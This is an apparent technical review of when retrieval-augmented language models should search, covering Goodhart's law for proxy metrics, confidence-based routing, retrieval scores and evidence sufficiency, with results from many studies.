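Selection is a problem because only some users leave a signal. Suppose one route pleases 900 of 1,000 people. If one in 50 of the pleased users and one in ten of the rest leave a rating, the operator sees 18 good ratings and 10 bad ones, or 64% approval. Suppose another route pleases only 800 of 1,000, and its unhappy users mostly close the page, so only one in 100 of them leaves a rating. If pleased users rate as often as before, that route gets 16 good ratings and two bad ones, or 89% approval, so it looks much better than the first route even though it pleases fewer people.

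Some proxies track their target well until someone optimises for them. In a company's logs, opening a source may correlate with better decisions. If the company then rewards its router for every source people open, the router may learn to leave important facts out of the answer, because people then have to open sources to find them.

Finally, what people do can conflict with what they endorse. A shopper who sets out to compare delivery vans but spends 40 minutes watching videos of sports cars may regret it. Her recorded viewing time could be accurate, so measuring her behaviour better would not resolve the conflict, and the operator would have to ask her what she had wanted.

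### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote the popular version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It covers several distinct mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

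The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from noise. In the simplest model, the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error. Anyone who picks the option with the highest M picks partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error. Suppose a company tests 50 routing rules for a week and keeps the one with the most approval. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the winner's true advantage over the average rule will on average be half of what the company measured. The winner is still the best choice, because in this model choosing on M raises the expected value of G, though by less than the measured gain in M.

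In the extremal variant, optimisation moves the system into a range where the old relationship fails. Users may have preferred longer answers in logs where every answer had 100 to 300 words, but that is little evidence of how they would judge answers of 2,000 words. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal one as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

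The causal variant arises when an intervention raises the metric without advancing the goal, or breaks the link between them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning. In the adversarial variant, other people cause the failure while pursuing their own goals. A car dealer who learns that a search system favours passages resembling the question can fill his pages with likely questions, raising his retrieval scores without improving his advice.

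The harm from optimising a proxy depends partly on how large its rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. With a long tail, the highest scores may come mostly from huge errors. Time spent probably has such a tail, since someone who leaves a tab open overnight can appear to have read for nine hours, whereas a rating on a five-point scale can't be wrong by more than four points.

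### What a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that perfectly measures some of the things people value and omits the rest. In its model, the world has L attributes, and the user's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the user can't have a lot of everything. The system maximises a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes.

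They first prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the system could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute a little further to increase a measured one. Their second, stronger theorem is that if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough, optimisation eventually pushes the user's true utility below any given level.

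They illustrate this with a content feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest at 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the feed starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. Optimizing a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

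The second theorem requires a condition called compactness, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum is low enough, and in practice it may not be. In one of his examples, true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the system maximises happiness alone. Beauty falls to zero and the total ends at about 4.25, which is a gain if both started at 2 (a total of 4) but a loss if both started at 3 (a total of 6). The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and proxies can fail for those functions too.

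Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than they are now.

This condition is easier to apply to a router, which chooses from a fixed set of routes and can't make things worse than the worst of those choices. Suppose an operator measures speed and approval but not whether users can check an answer. The operator can then ask whether a product with no checkable answers would be worse than today's, however fast and popular it was. It probably would be for medical questions, but it might make little difference for a question about the height of a van.

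### When modest optimisation helps

Companies do improve products using imperfect measures, though the problems described so far might seem to rule that out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected value never lowers the expected value of the true goal. According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), only rescaled copies of the true goal in effect meet that requirement, so it excludes almost every proxy anyone would use.

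Laidlaw and colleagues start instead from a base policy, which is how a system behaves before anyone optimises it. A proxy is correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true goal under that policy. A correlated proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to a worse true outcome than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars try to improve traffic, with average speed as the proxy. When people drive normally, higher average speed is correlated with shorter journey times. But the cars that maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

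Approval in the invented example fits both definitions. A base policy that picks routes by coin toss yields 8,900 good decisions. Under that policy, approval rates correlate with good-decision rates at about 0.37 across the four combinations of request and route. Maximising approval reduces good decisions to 8,600.

The proposed remedy is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the base policy. Write ΔM for the improvement in the proxy, ΔG for the change in the goal, and σ for the standard deviation of each under the base policy. Then Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

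ΔG/σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [ ΔM/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

The χ² term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows quickly when the new policy often does things the old one rarely did. If the bracket is positive, the goal must have improved, even if nobody measured it.

In all five of their simulated tasks, optimising with a penalty of this kind beat the base policy, while optimising without one did worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the base policy scored −2,280, optimisation without a penalty −57,380 and optimisation with a penalty −1,150. Training on the true goal scored −930. The penalty helped much less in a pandemic simulation, where it raised the score from −12.3 to −11.2, while training on the true goal reached −2.7. These results also overstate the method's benefit, because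 they use the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by their scores on the true goal, which an operator with only a proxy could not measure. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimises for the worst case among all proxies with the same correlation.

Moving slowly helps only if the first step is in the right direction. In the approval example, switching a comparison from search to a direct answer raises expected approval by 0.05 but lowers the expected number of good decisions by 0.3, so even a small step does harm. The formula does not guarantee an improvement here. For a complete switch from the coin toss to direct answers, its lower limit is a loss of about 5.4 percentage points, and the actual loss is three points. For smaller switches, both terms in the bracket shrink in proportion, so the bracket stays negative.

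According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a small enough improvement in a proxy improves true utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources and the system gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for measured ones. As the measured attributes increase, others become more valuable and the proxy has to change. Neth objects that following this rule requires measuring true utility, which was the original difficulty. He prefers the less demanding rule of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things start to get worse. An operator would then need to know only the direction of change, but even that requires some evidence about users' decisions.

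For the invented system, an operator could get that evidence from a small experiment by randomly sending half of 200 comparisons to each route and grading the decisions that people made. The expected difference of 30 percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so the test would almost certainly detect it. Grading the 200 decisions would take the most work, and the proxy was supposed to avoid that work.

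## The model's confidence in its own answer

Much of the research on adaptive retrieval uses the model's confidence to decide whether to search. If the model is confident in its closed-book answer, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it searches.

### How systems compute confidence

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The length-normalised log-probability averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the n tokens it actually wrote:

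s = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the height of a van in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The average logarithm is −0.34, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. Multiplying the three probabilities would give 0.36, and the product would shrink as answers got longer. Averaging lets a system compare short answers with long ones.

Entropy also accounts for the tokens the model didn't write. At a given position, it equals −Σ p log p over all candidate tokens, which is zero if one candidate has all the probability and 1.39 if four are equally likely. Some systems compute it only over the first few tokens of a draft. Both scores can indicate doubt when the model is only uncertain how to word an answer, for example as "2.5 metres" or "250 centimetres". Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning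 and measuring how spread out they are across the groups, but this takes more computation.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes next to its answer when prompted for one. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) used it for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 because the service used to access these models returned no usable token probabilities.

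Whichever score s is used, the router searches if s is below a threshold t. Dong, Qin and Shah chose t by trying 41 values on questions with known answers and keeping the most accurate one that stayed within the search budget. They then applied it unchanged to new questions.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

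A model's confidence can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. This happens if its confidence is 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, which is far too high for the wrong answers. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. If a model is right on 70% of questions and its confidence is 70% on all of them, a router can't use that score to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

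Recalibration that keeps requests in the same order doesn't change the router's decisions under a tuned threshold, because s < t exactly when f(s) < f(t) for any increasing function f. Dong, Qin and Shah confirmed this. For one model on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.65 to 0.03. The router's decisions stayed the same in all 50 combinations of setting and signal that they checked.

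Calibration matters if the threshold comes from a cost calculation, such as a rule to search whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10%. It also matters if an operator copies a threshold from one model to another. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, tuning led both GPT-5.5 and Gemini to search unless the model stated complete certainty. With this same threshold, GPT-5.5 searched for 98.5% of questions and Gemini for 62.8%.

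### Confidence against a lottery

Dong, Qin and Shah ran the most careful test of confidence as a routing signal. Their router could give the model zero, one or five passages, and they compared it with the best simple policy under the same cap on average passages per question. A simple policy either uses the same number of passages for every question or chooses randomly between two numbers. A router can beat this baseline only if it tends to give more passages to questions where they help more.

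The experiments used seven settings of about 2,000 questions each and two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model (8 billion and 32 billion parameters). In three settings, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer. In the other four, the system had to search 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The first two columns of numbers show accuracy, and the others show the router's lead over the best simple policy in percentage points.

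| Questions, model, source | No passages | Five passages | Lead, cap of 0.5 | Lead, cap of 2 | Lead, cap of 2, equal delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | +7.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | +5.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 14.7% | 30.8% | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | +3.7 | +5.1 | +4.4 |
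| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | +2.9 | +0.6 | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | +1.2 | +3.5 | +3.2 |

With an average of half a passage per question, routing by the model's confidence scored 1.0 to 7.5 points higher than the lottery across all seven settings. In the pools, both policies gave one passage to half of the questions, but the router chose the half on which the model was least confident.

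With a larger budget, the router had almost nothing to gain, because the passages in the pools rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the simple policy could also read two or three passages every time, the router trailed it by 1.3 points on TriviaQA with a cap of two and by 2.1 points on Natural Questions with a cap of three.

Searching did more damage on Wikipedia. For the 32B model on TriviaQA, adding five passages corrected 9.2% of answers but turned 15.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. The best simple policy was never to search. A perfect router could have gained 9.2 points over never searching. The confidence router searched for about one question in seven and gained one point.

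The ranking results explain most of this pattern. Among questions where the first passage changed whether the answer was right, low confidence separated rescues from harms with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, and most of those values were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Confidence therefore helps somewhat in deciding whether to search, but hardly at all in deciding how much to read.

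Retrieval scores sometimes did better than confidence at the second task. They reached 0.69 on the Natural Questions pools, against 0.50 for confidence, and 0.61 on the MS MARCO pools, against 0.44. They showed no advantage on the TriviaQA pools or on Wikipedia, so the pattern is worth testing on a system's own traffic but is not yet a general rule.

A decent ranking still doesn't guarantee a gain. The 8B model's confidence ranked the first passage reasonably well on Natural Questions with Wikipedia (0.68), but the router gained only 0.6 points at a cap of two. Searching helped this model by 8.6 points on average, so skipping a search meant losing an expected benefit that the ranking had to outweigh.

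One of the larger gains also depends on how the researchers scored answers. They accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, and the 32B model wrote longer answers when it had passages to read. When they required an exact match, the 32B model's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6. The 8B model's gain on TriviaQA with Wikipedia was still 5.3 points.

### The delay from asking first

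To get the confidence score, the model generates a closed-book answer, a step called the probe. This takes nearly as long as answering with a passage because most of the time goes into writing tokens rather than reading the prompt. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the probe took an estimated 107 milliseconds, and searching and answering from one passage took 132.

If the router skips a share x of searches, its average delay is about 107 + (1 − x) · 132 milliseconds. Always searching takes 132 milliseconds, so the router is faster only if it skips more than 107/132, or 81%, of searches. To be faster than a system that always reads five passages, which takes 201 milliseconds, it needs to skip more than 53%.

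Dong, Qin and Shah therefore repeated the comparison at equal delay, and the router lost in all three pool settings and in one of the four Wikipedia settings. The worst case was the Natural Questions pools with a cap of half a passage, where a 5.4-point lead became a 16.2-point deficit. The time spent on probes would have been enough to supply passages for many more questions. The router kept its lead in the other three Wikipedia settings because it skipped 60% to 86% of searches, so the probe usually supplied the final answer.

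These timings come from a single graphics processor handling one request at a time, with a local index that returned a passage in 18 milliseconds. A live web search probably takes longer, so skipping it would save more time.

An operator could run a pilot to find out which case applies, but a small one may mislead. The researchers used 400 labelled questions to pick the fastest policy within one point of the best fixed policy. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, that policy missed the target on the remaining questions in 56% of trials. A stricter rule that allowed for sampling error cut this to 10%.

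### Commercial models and more elaborate methods

Sah and colleagues tested newer and stronger models on 3,000 questions from six datasets in July 2026. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The average F1 across all models and datasets was 0.401 for never searching, 0.467 for always searching, and 0.483 for routing by stated confidence. Routing beat always searching in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. After correction for the number of tests, only three differences remained significant, two favouring routing and one favouring always searching.

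Even the two significant wins are somewhat doubtful. One was for GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, where the router searched for 98.8% of the questions. Skipping the other 1.2% could have raised the average score by at most 0.012, but the reported gain was 0.034. On another dataset, GPT-5.5 searched for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than the always-search policy, a difference about as large as the overall gain. Something other than routing must explain this difference, such as the different prompts, failed calls or chance.

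Directly comparing answers with and without search gives a cleaner result. The models were badly overconfident. GPT-5.5 stated 85% confidence on average, but only 36% of its answers matched exactly. Lower confidence still modestly predicted which questions would benefit from a search (AUROC 0.63). The router fetched 20.4% fewer passages than always searching, but the probe raised token use by 28.2%.

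More elaborate signals don't clearly solve the problem. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 27 uncertainty scores with eight purpose-built methods, using one 8-billion-parameter Llama model and six datasets. On Natural Questions, a simple rule based on the highest token entropy in the answer got 50.6% right with 1.7 model calls per question. A method that checks whether answers agree across languages and models got 49.4% with 55 calls. Always searching got 49.6%, only one percentage point less than the simple rule.

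Simple scores did worse on questions that require several facts. On one such dataset, the best of the 27 scores reached 38.4%, compared with 45.6% for DRAGIN, a method that can search repeatedly while it writes. DRAGIN was close to chance at identifying which questions the model could answer from memory, so its advantage probably came from the extra searches. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets, and a rule tuned on one tended to search more often when applied to another.

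### Confident errors

These experiments all compare answers with an answer key. The argument for using confidence in a router meant to serve users has more steps: a confident answer is probably correct, a correct answer gives the user what she needs, and so a search would only waste her time.

The AUROC values show that the first step often fails, and it can fail even when the model has the right answer stored. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly and placed them in a new context, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. In 10% to 40% of those errors, its confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found a similar range of 9% to 43%.

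The versions trained to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than the basic versions. About 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments also leave out anything a model learnt wrongly, which is another source of confident errors.

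Searching can make a model more confident in its wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that a small Qwen model got wrong in all three set-ups. On Natural Questions, its average stated confidence in these wrong answers was 88% from memory, 90% when it could search and 95% after training to use search. When the model could run code on mathematics problems, training lowered its confidence in wrong answers, from 97% to 87% on one test. The paper's explanation is that code returns a definite result, while search results are noisy and can seem to support a wrong answer.

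This pilot used a single model with 3 billion parameters, and other evidence is mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, cites other work in which search improved calibration on general questions. If the Qwen result carries over to larger models, confidence should be used cautiously in deciding when a router stops searching. Xuan and colleagues cut the calibration error by up to 68% by penalising confident errors in training.

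### Facts that have changed

A model trained in 2022 has little reason to be unsure about who coached a football club that year, even if the coach has since changed. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left years earlier. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores can identify outdated facts, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Token entropy, semantic entropy and several other existing methods performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57.

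The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using examples labelled as changed or unchanged, and it scored 0.83 to 0.95. To check that it wasn't just reacting to the wording, they gave pairs of models with different training cut-offs identical questions about facts that had changed between those dates. The classifier gave the older model the higher "changed" score at least 97.5% of the time.

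The six models were fairly old, with cut-offs no later than June 2024, and the questions covered only four kinds of fact. The classifier also needs access to the model's activations, which most customers of commercial models don't have. A router could simply search whenever a question concerns something that changes often, such as this month's lease prices, but slower changes are harder to catch this way. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cut-off, and warns that a model may rely on recently outdated medical knowledge when it gives health advice.

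### Searches that cannot help

The router also assumes that search will help when the model is unsure. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate need (the model can't answer well alone) from utility (the search improves the answer). They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 entities from real chat logs. Web search improved only 44% of the descriptions that had been poor or middling on factual accuracy, and it made 32% of the good ones worse.

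GPT-5.5 was not much better at deciding when to search. It scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it made the choice itself and searched for 32% of the entities. Picking the better of the answers with and without search each time would have scored 0.94, although some of that gap is probably luck, as it was with the web agents. Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the internal states of six open models. These predicted need better than most of the models' own reports did, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict utility, which also depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it.

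Unanswerable questions, such as what the van will be worth in ten years, are the extreme case. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them with no definite answer. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of responses to the other half that appropriately withheld a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while it withheld answers less and less often. Low confidence is the right response to an unanswerable question, and a router that treats it as a reason to search can end up giving the user a confident guess.

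### Correct answers that leave something out

A correct, current answer may still not be what the user needs. In the car experiment, the 4Runner's seats-up cargo figure was true but answered a different question, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Users often leave out details that change the answer. Xie and colleagues included underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. The models held back or asked for clarification on only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. This suggests that models often settle on one reading and answer it, but it is indirect evidence about confidence scores because the researchers recorded what the models did, not how confident they were.

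A model might have high and justified confidence that the smaller of the shopper's two cars has the lower monthly payment. But if she needs to know which one will cost her business less, the answer also has to cover insurance, fuel and how many trips she would make with a full load. Wu and colleagues scored completeness and relevance separately from factual accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B, and again found that search helped some answers and harmed others. But the judge, another language model, rated how complete each description was in general and had no information about what a particular reader was trying to decide.

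## Retrieval scores and whether the evidence suffices

After a search, the router can evaluate the retrieved passages as well as the model's confidence. It usually scores the passages by how closely they match the question.

### How a search engine scores a match

A keyword score adds up weights for the words that a question and a passage share. Rare words count for more, often with a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose a shopper asks for a 4Runner's cargo space with the seats folded, and the collection has a million passages. If 1,000 contain "4Runner", 10,000 contain "folded" and 100,000 contain "cargo", the weights are 6.9, 4.6 and 2.3. A passage that gives only the seats-up figure and doesn't mention folding covers 67% of the total weight. A passage that refers readers to the brochure for the folded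 cargo figure of the 4Runner covers all of it, but doesn't contain the figure. Real formulas also adjust for repetition and length, but these adjustments don't measure whether a passage contains the answer.

Many systems also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the question's list q and the passage's list p:

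similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Embeddings can connect "cargo" with "load space", which a keyword score can't. But systems usually compute a passage's embedding before anyone asks a question, so one list of numbers has to summarise the whole passage. A passage that gives the load space with the seats folded may have almost the same direction as one that gives it with the seats upright.

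A search of this kind also returns its top few passages even if the collection doesn't contain the answer, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. They tested how well word overlap separates answerable from unanswerable questions on SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading test, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overlap scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were about a different subject, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the same passage. Word overlap is therefore nearly useless for detecting that a passage on the right subject lacks the answer.

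### Predicting whether a search went well

The spread of the scores also gives some information. If the top four passages score 0.82, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59, the first stands out, which may mean the engine found something specific. But that passage may only repeat the question's words, and nearly equal scores may mean many pages answer the question equally well.

Checking whether passages agree can expose an isolated mistake, but it doesn't help if several pages copied the same wrong figure. Disagreement is a useful warning, and it can appear even within one results page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found worrying inconsistencies between the two kinds of answer when Google showed both.

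Query performance prediction is the attempt to forecast how successful a search will be. Some predictors use only the query, for example how specific its words are. Others use the results, including the standard deviation of their scores. *RAQG-QPP* (2026) adds variants of the query. Predictors traditionally estimate how well the engine ranks relevant documents, but a router needs an estimate of how much the documents will improve the answer.

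*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) comes closer to that target by separately predicting the gain from using the passages instead of answering without them and the quality of the final answer. On Natural Questions, combining several kinds of predictor gave the most accurate forecasts. Those forecasts may still be too inaccurate for routing, and the result comes from only one dataset of factual questions. Retrieval scores also had mixed results in experiments by Dong, Qin and Shah.

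### Four properties behind one score

It is tempting to read a high score as general confidence in the retrieved evidence. That runs together four properties:

- topical match, meaning that the passages are about the right subject;
- sufficiency, meaning that they contain enough to answer the question;
- truth, meaning that what they state is correct;
- faithfulness, meaning that the system's answer reports them correctly.

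Suppose the shopper asks how much a van holds with its rear seats folded, and the true figure is 2,500 litres. In each row below, the passage closely matches her question, but exactly one of the other properties is missing.

| What fails | Passage | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | The van holds 1,300 litres with the rear seats up, and the seats fold flat. | It holds 1,300 litres with the seats up. |
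| Truth | With the rear seats folded, the van holds 2,900 litres. | It holds 2,900 litres. |
| Faithfulness | The van holds 1,300 litres with the rear seats up and 2,500 with them folded. | It holds 1,300 litres with the seats folded. |

A router can check match and sufficiency before the system writes an answer, but it can check faithfulness only afterward. Checking truth requires evidence from outside the passage.

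### Google's test of sufficiency

Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* calls relevance alone "the wrong thing to measure". It summarises *Sufficient Context*, a 2024 study by Joren, Zhang and colleagues that appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They define passages as sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

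Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a live system can use it. People labelled 115 deliberately hard question-passage pairs, many with passages that mentioned the right subject without answering the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels when given instructions and one worked example, and with 87% when given only the instructions.

Joren and colleagues then had five models answer the same questions. The passages were insufficient for 52 of them.

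| Model | Right, insufficient | Abstained, insufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Wrong, sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

With insufficient passages, the models answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time, although all five abstained more often than that. On three larger benchmarks, where a model labeled whether the passages were sufficient, wrong answers often outnumbered abstentions. Models also abstained less when they were given passages. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer.

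Chen, Hua and Xiao say the study found a much larger rise in wrong answers, from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. These figures are a poor guide to models in general. No model in the human-labelled set came close to 66%, and on one benchmark a small Mistral model got slightly more questions wrong from memory (63.6%) than with passages (59.4%).

All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more reliably.

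### When the passages fall short

The table suggests that abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would suit some models much better than others. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rule would have prevented 21 wrong answers and lost 5 right ones. For GPT-4o, it would have prevented 8 wrong answers and lost 12 right ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least one and a half times as much harm as a right answer did good. These counts are small, but the larger benchmarks also suggest that the rule would lose many right answers, since the three strongest models were right on 33% to 61% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. In other cases, the model could answer without the passages, or the passages supplied one missing piece of information.

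Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence and let the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions the system did answer, the share answered correctly rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. Adding the label did not improve results for Gemma on one benchmark.

Telling the model to recognize when the evidence is insufficient is simpler but unreliable. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 questions for which the evidence was insufficient. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the lowest rate, but it also refused 18.3% of 300 questions that it could have answered from the documents.

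The yes-or-no label is also too crude for many requests. *CLADE* (2026) argues that it fails to distinguish passages that narrow down the answer without settling it. For a shopper who needs at least 2,000 litres of load space, a page that puts the van's capacity between 2,400 and 2,600 litres is enough. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions where the evidence covers only some parts, so the model should answer those parts and abstain on the rest. A comparison of two vans is often like this, with good evidence on load space and none on insurance.

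A more detailed verdict also helps the router choose its next step. *MARA* (2026), a system for answering questions about documents, rates the evidence as sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient and uses feedback on what is missing to guide the next search.

### Cheaper ways to judge sufficiency

Asking a large model to assess every set of passages adds cost and delay. Chen, Hua and Xiao built a smaller scorer, RINSE, with three parts. The first checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, the second checks whether any passage offers an answer, and the third, a small language model, judges the passages together. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds in total on one graphics processor, less time than any of their 12 models typically needed to write a short answer.

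RINSE was tested on pairs of versions of the same example, one with sufficient evidence and one without. It gave the sufficient version the higher score 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets. A frontier model asked directly reached 78.4%, and the best of ten earlier methods reached 74.6%.

A router's task is harder than this test because it receives one set of passages and has to decide whether the score is high enough. Some of the datasets also contain shortcuts. On one, it was possible to identify the sufficient version 89.1% of the time from the number of passages alone. On that dataset's pairs of equal size, RINSE scored 77.3%, about the same as the frontier model.

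Sufficiency is especially hard to judge when the answer depends on several passages. To find out when the director of *Parasite* was born, a system needs one passage that names Bong Joon-ho and another that gives his birth year. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a system that applies if-then rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. It counts the evidence as sufficient if the result includes the answer, and otherwise lists what is missing. On questions that need several passages, it matched the sufficiency labels of a fast commercial model without an additional model call. Its judgment of sufficiency is guaranteed only if it has correctly identified what the question requires.

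### Sufficient passages that are false

By design, the definition of sufficiency allows the passages to contain a wrong answer, so a perfect sufficiency judge would approve the sentence about 2,900 litres in the van example.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this kind of failure on small open models. The experiment replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one. Almost every word stayed the same, so a match score would hardly change. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. The failure is unsurprising, since nothing in the altered passage reveals the change. A model could notice it only by comparing the passage with other passages or with its own memory, which may be out of date.

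A rating of the source's credibility adds outside evidence, but it describes the publisher's general record. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) distinguishes credibility from factuality with the example of an honest expert who once misremembers something. Similarly, a respected car magazine can print the wrong figure for a car's load volume.

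### Claims that the cited pages don't support

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, is the largest test of faithfulness in a deployed search product. They ran 55,393 trending queries on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and for 64.7% of the questions. The overall rate is far below the shares that Aral and colleagues found, but the samples differ greatly, since about half of the trending queries were about sports and few were questions.

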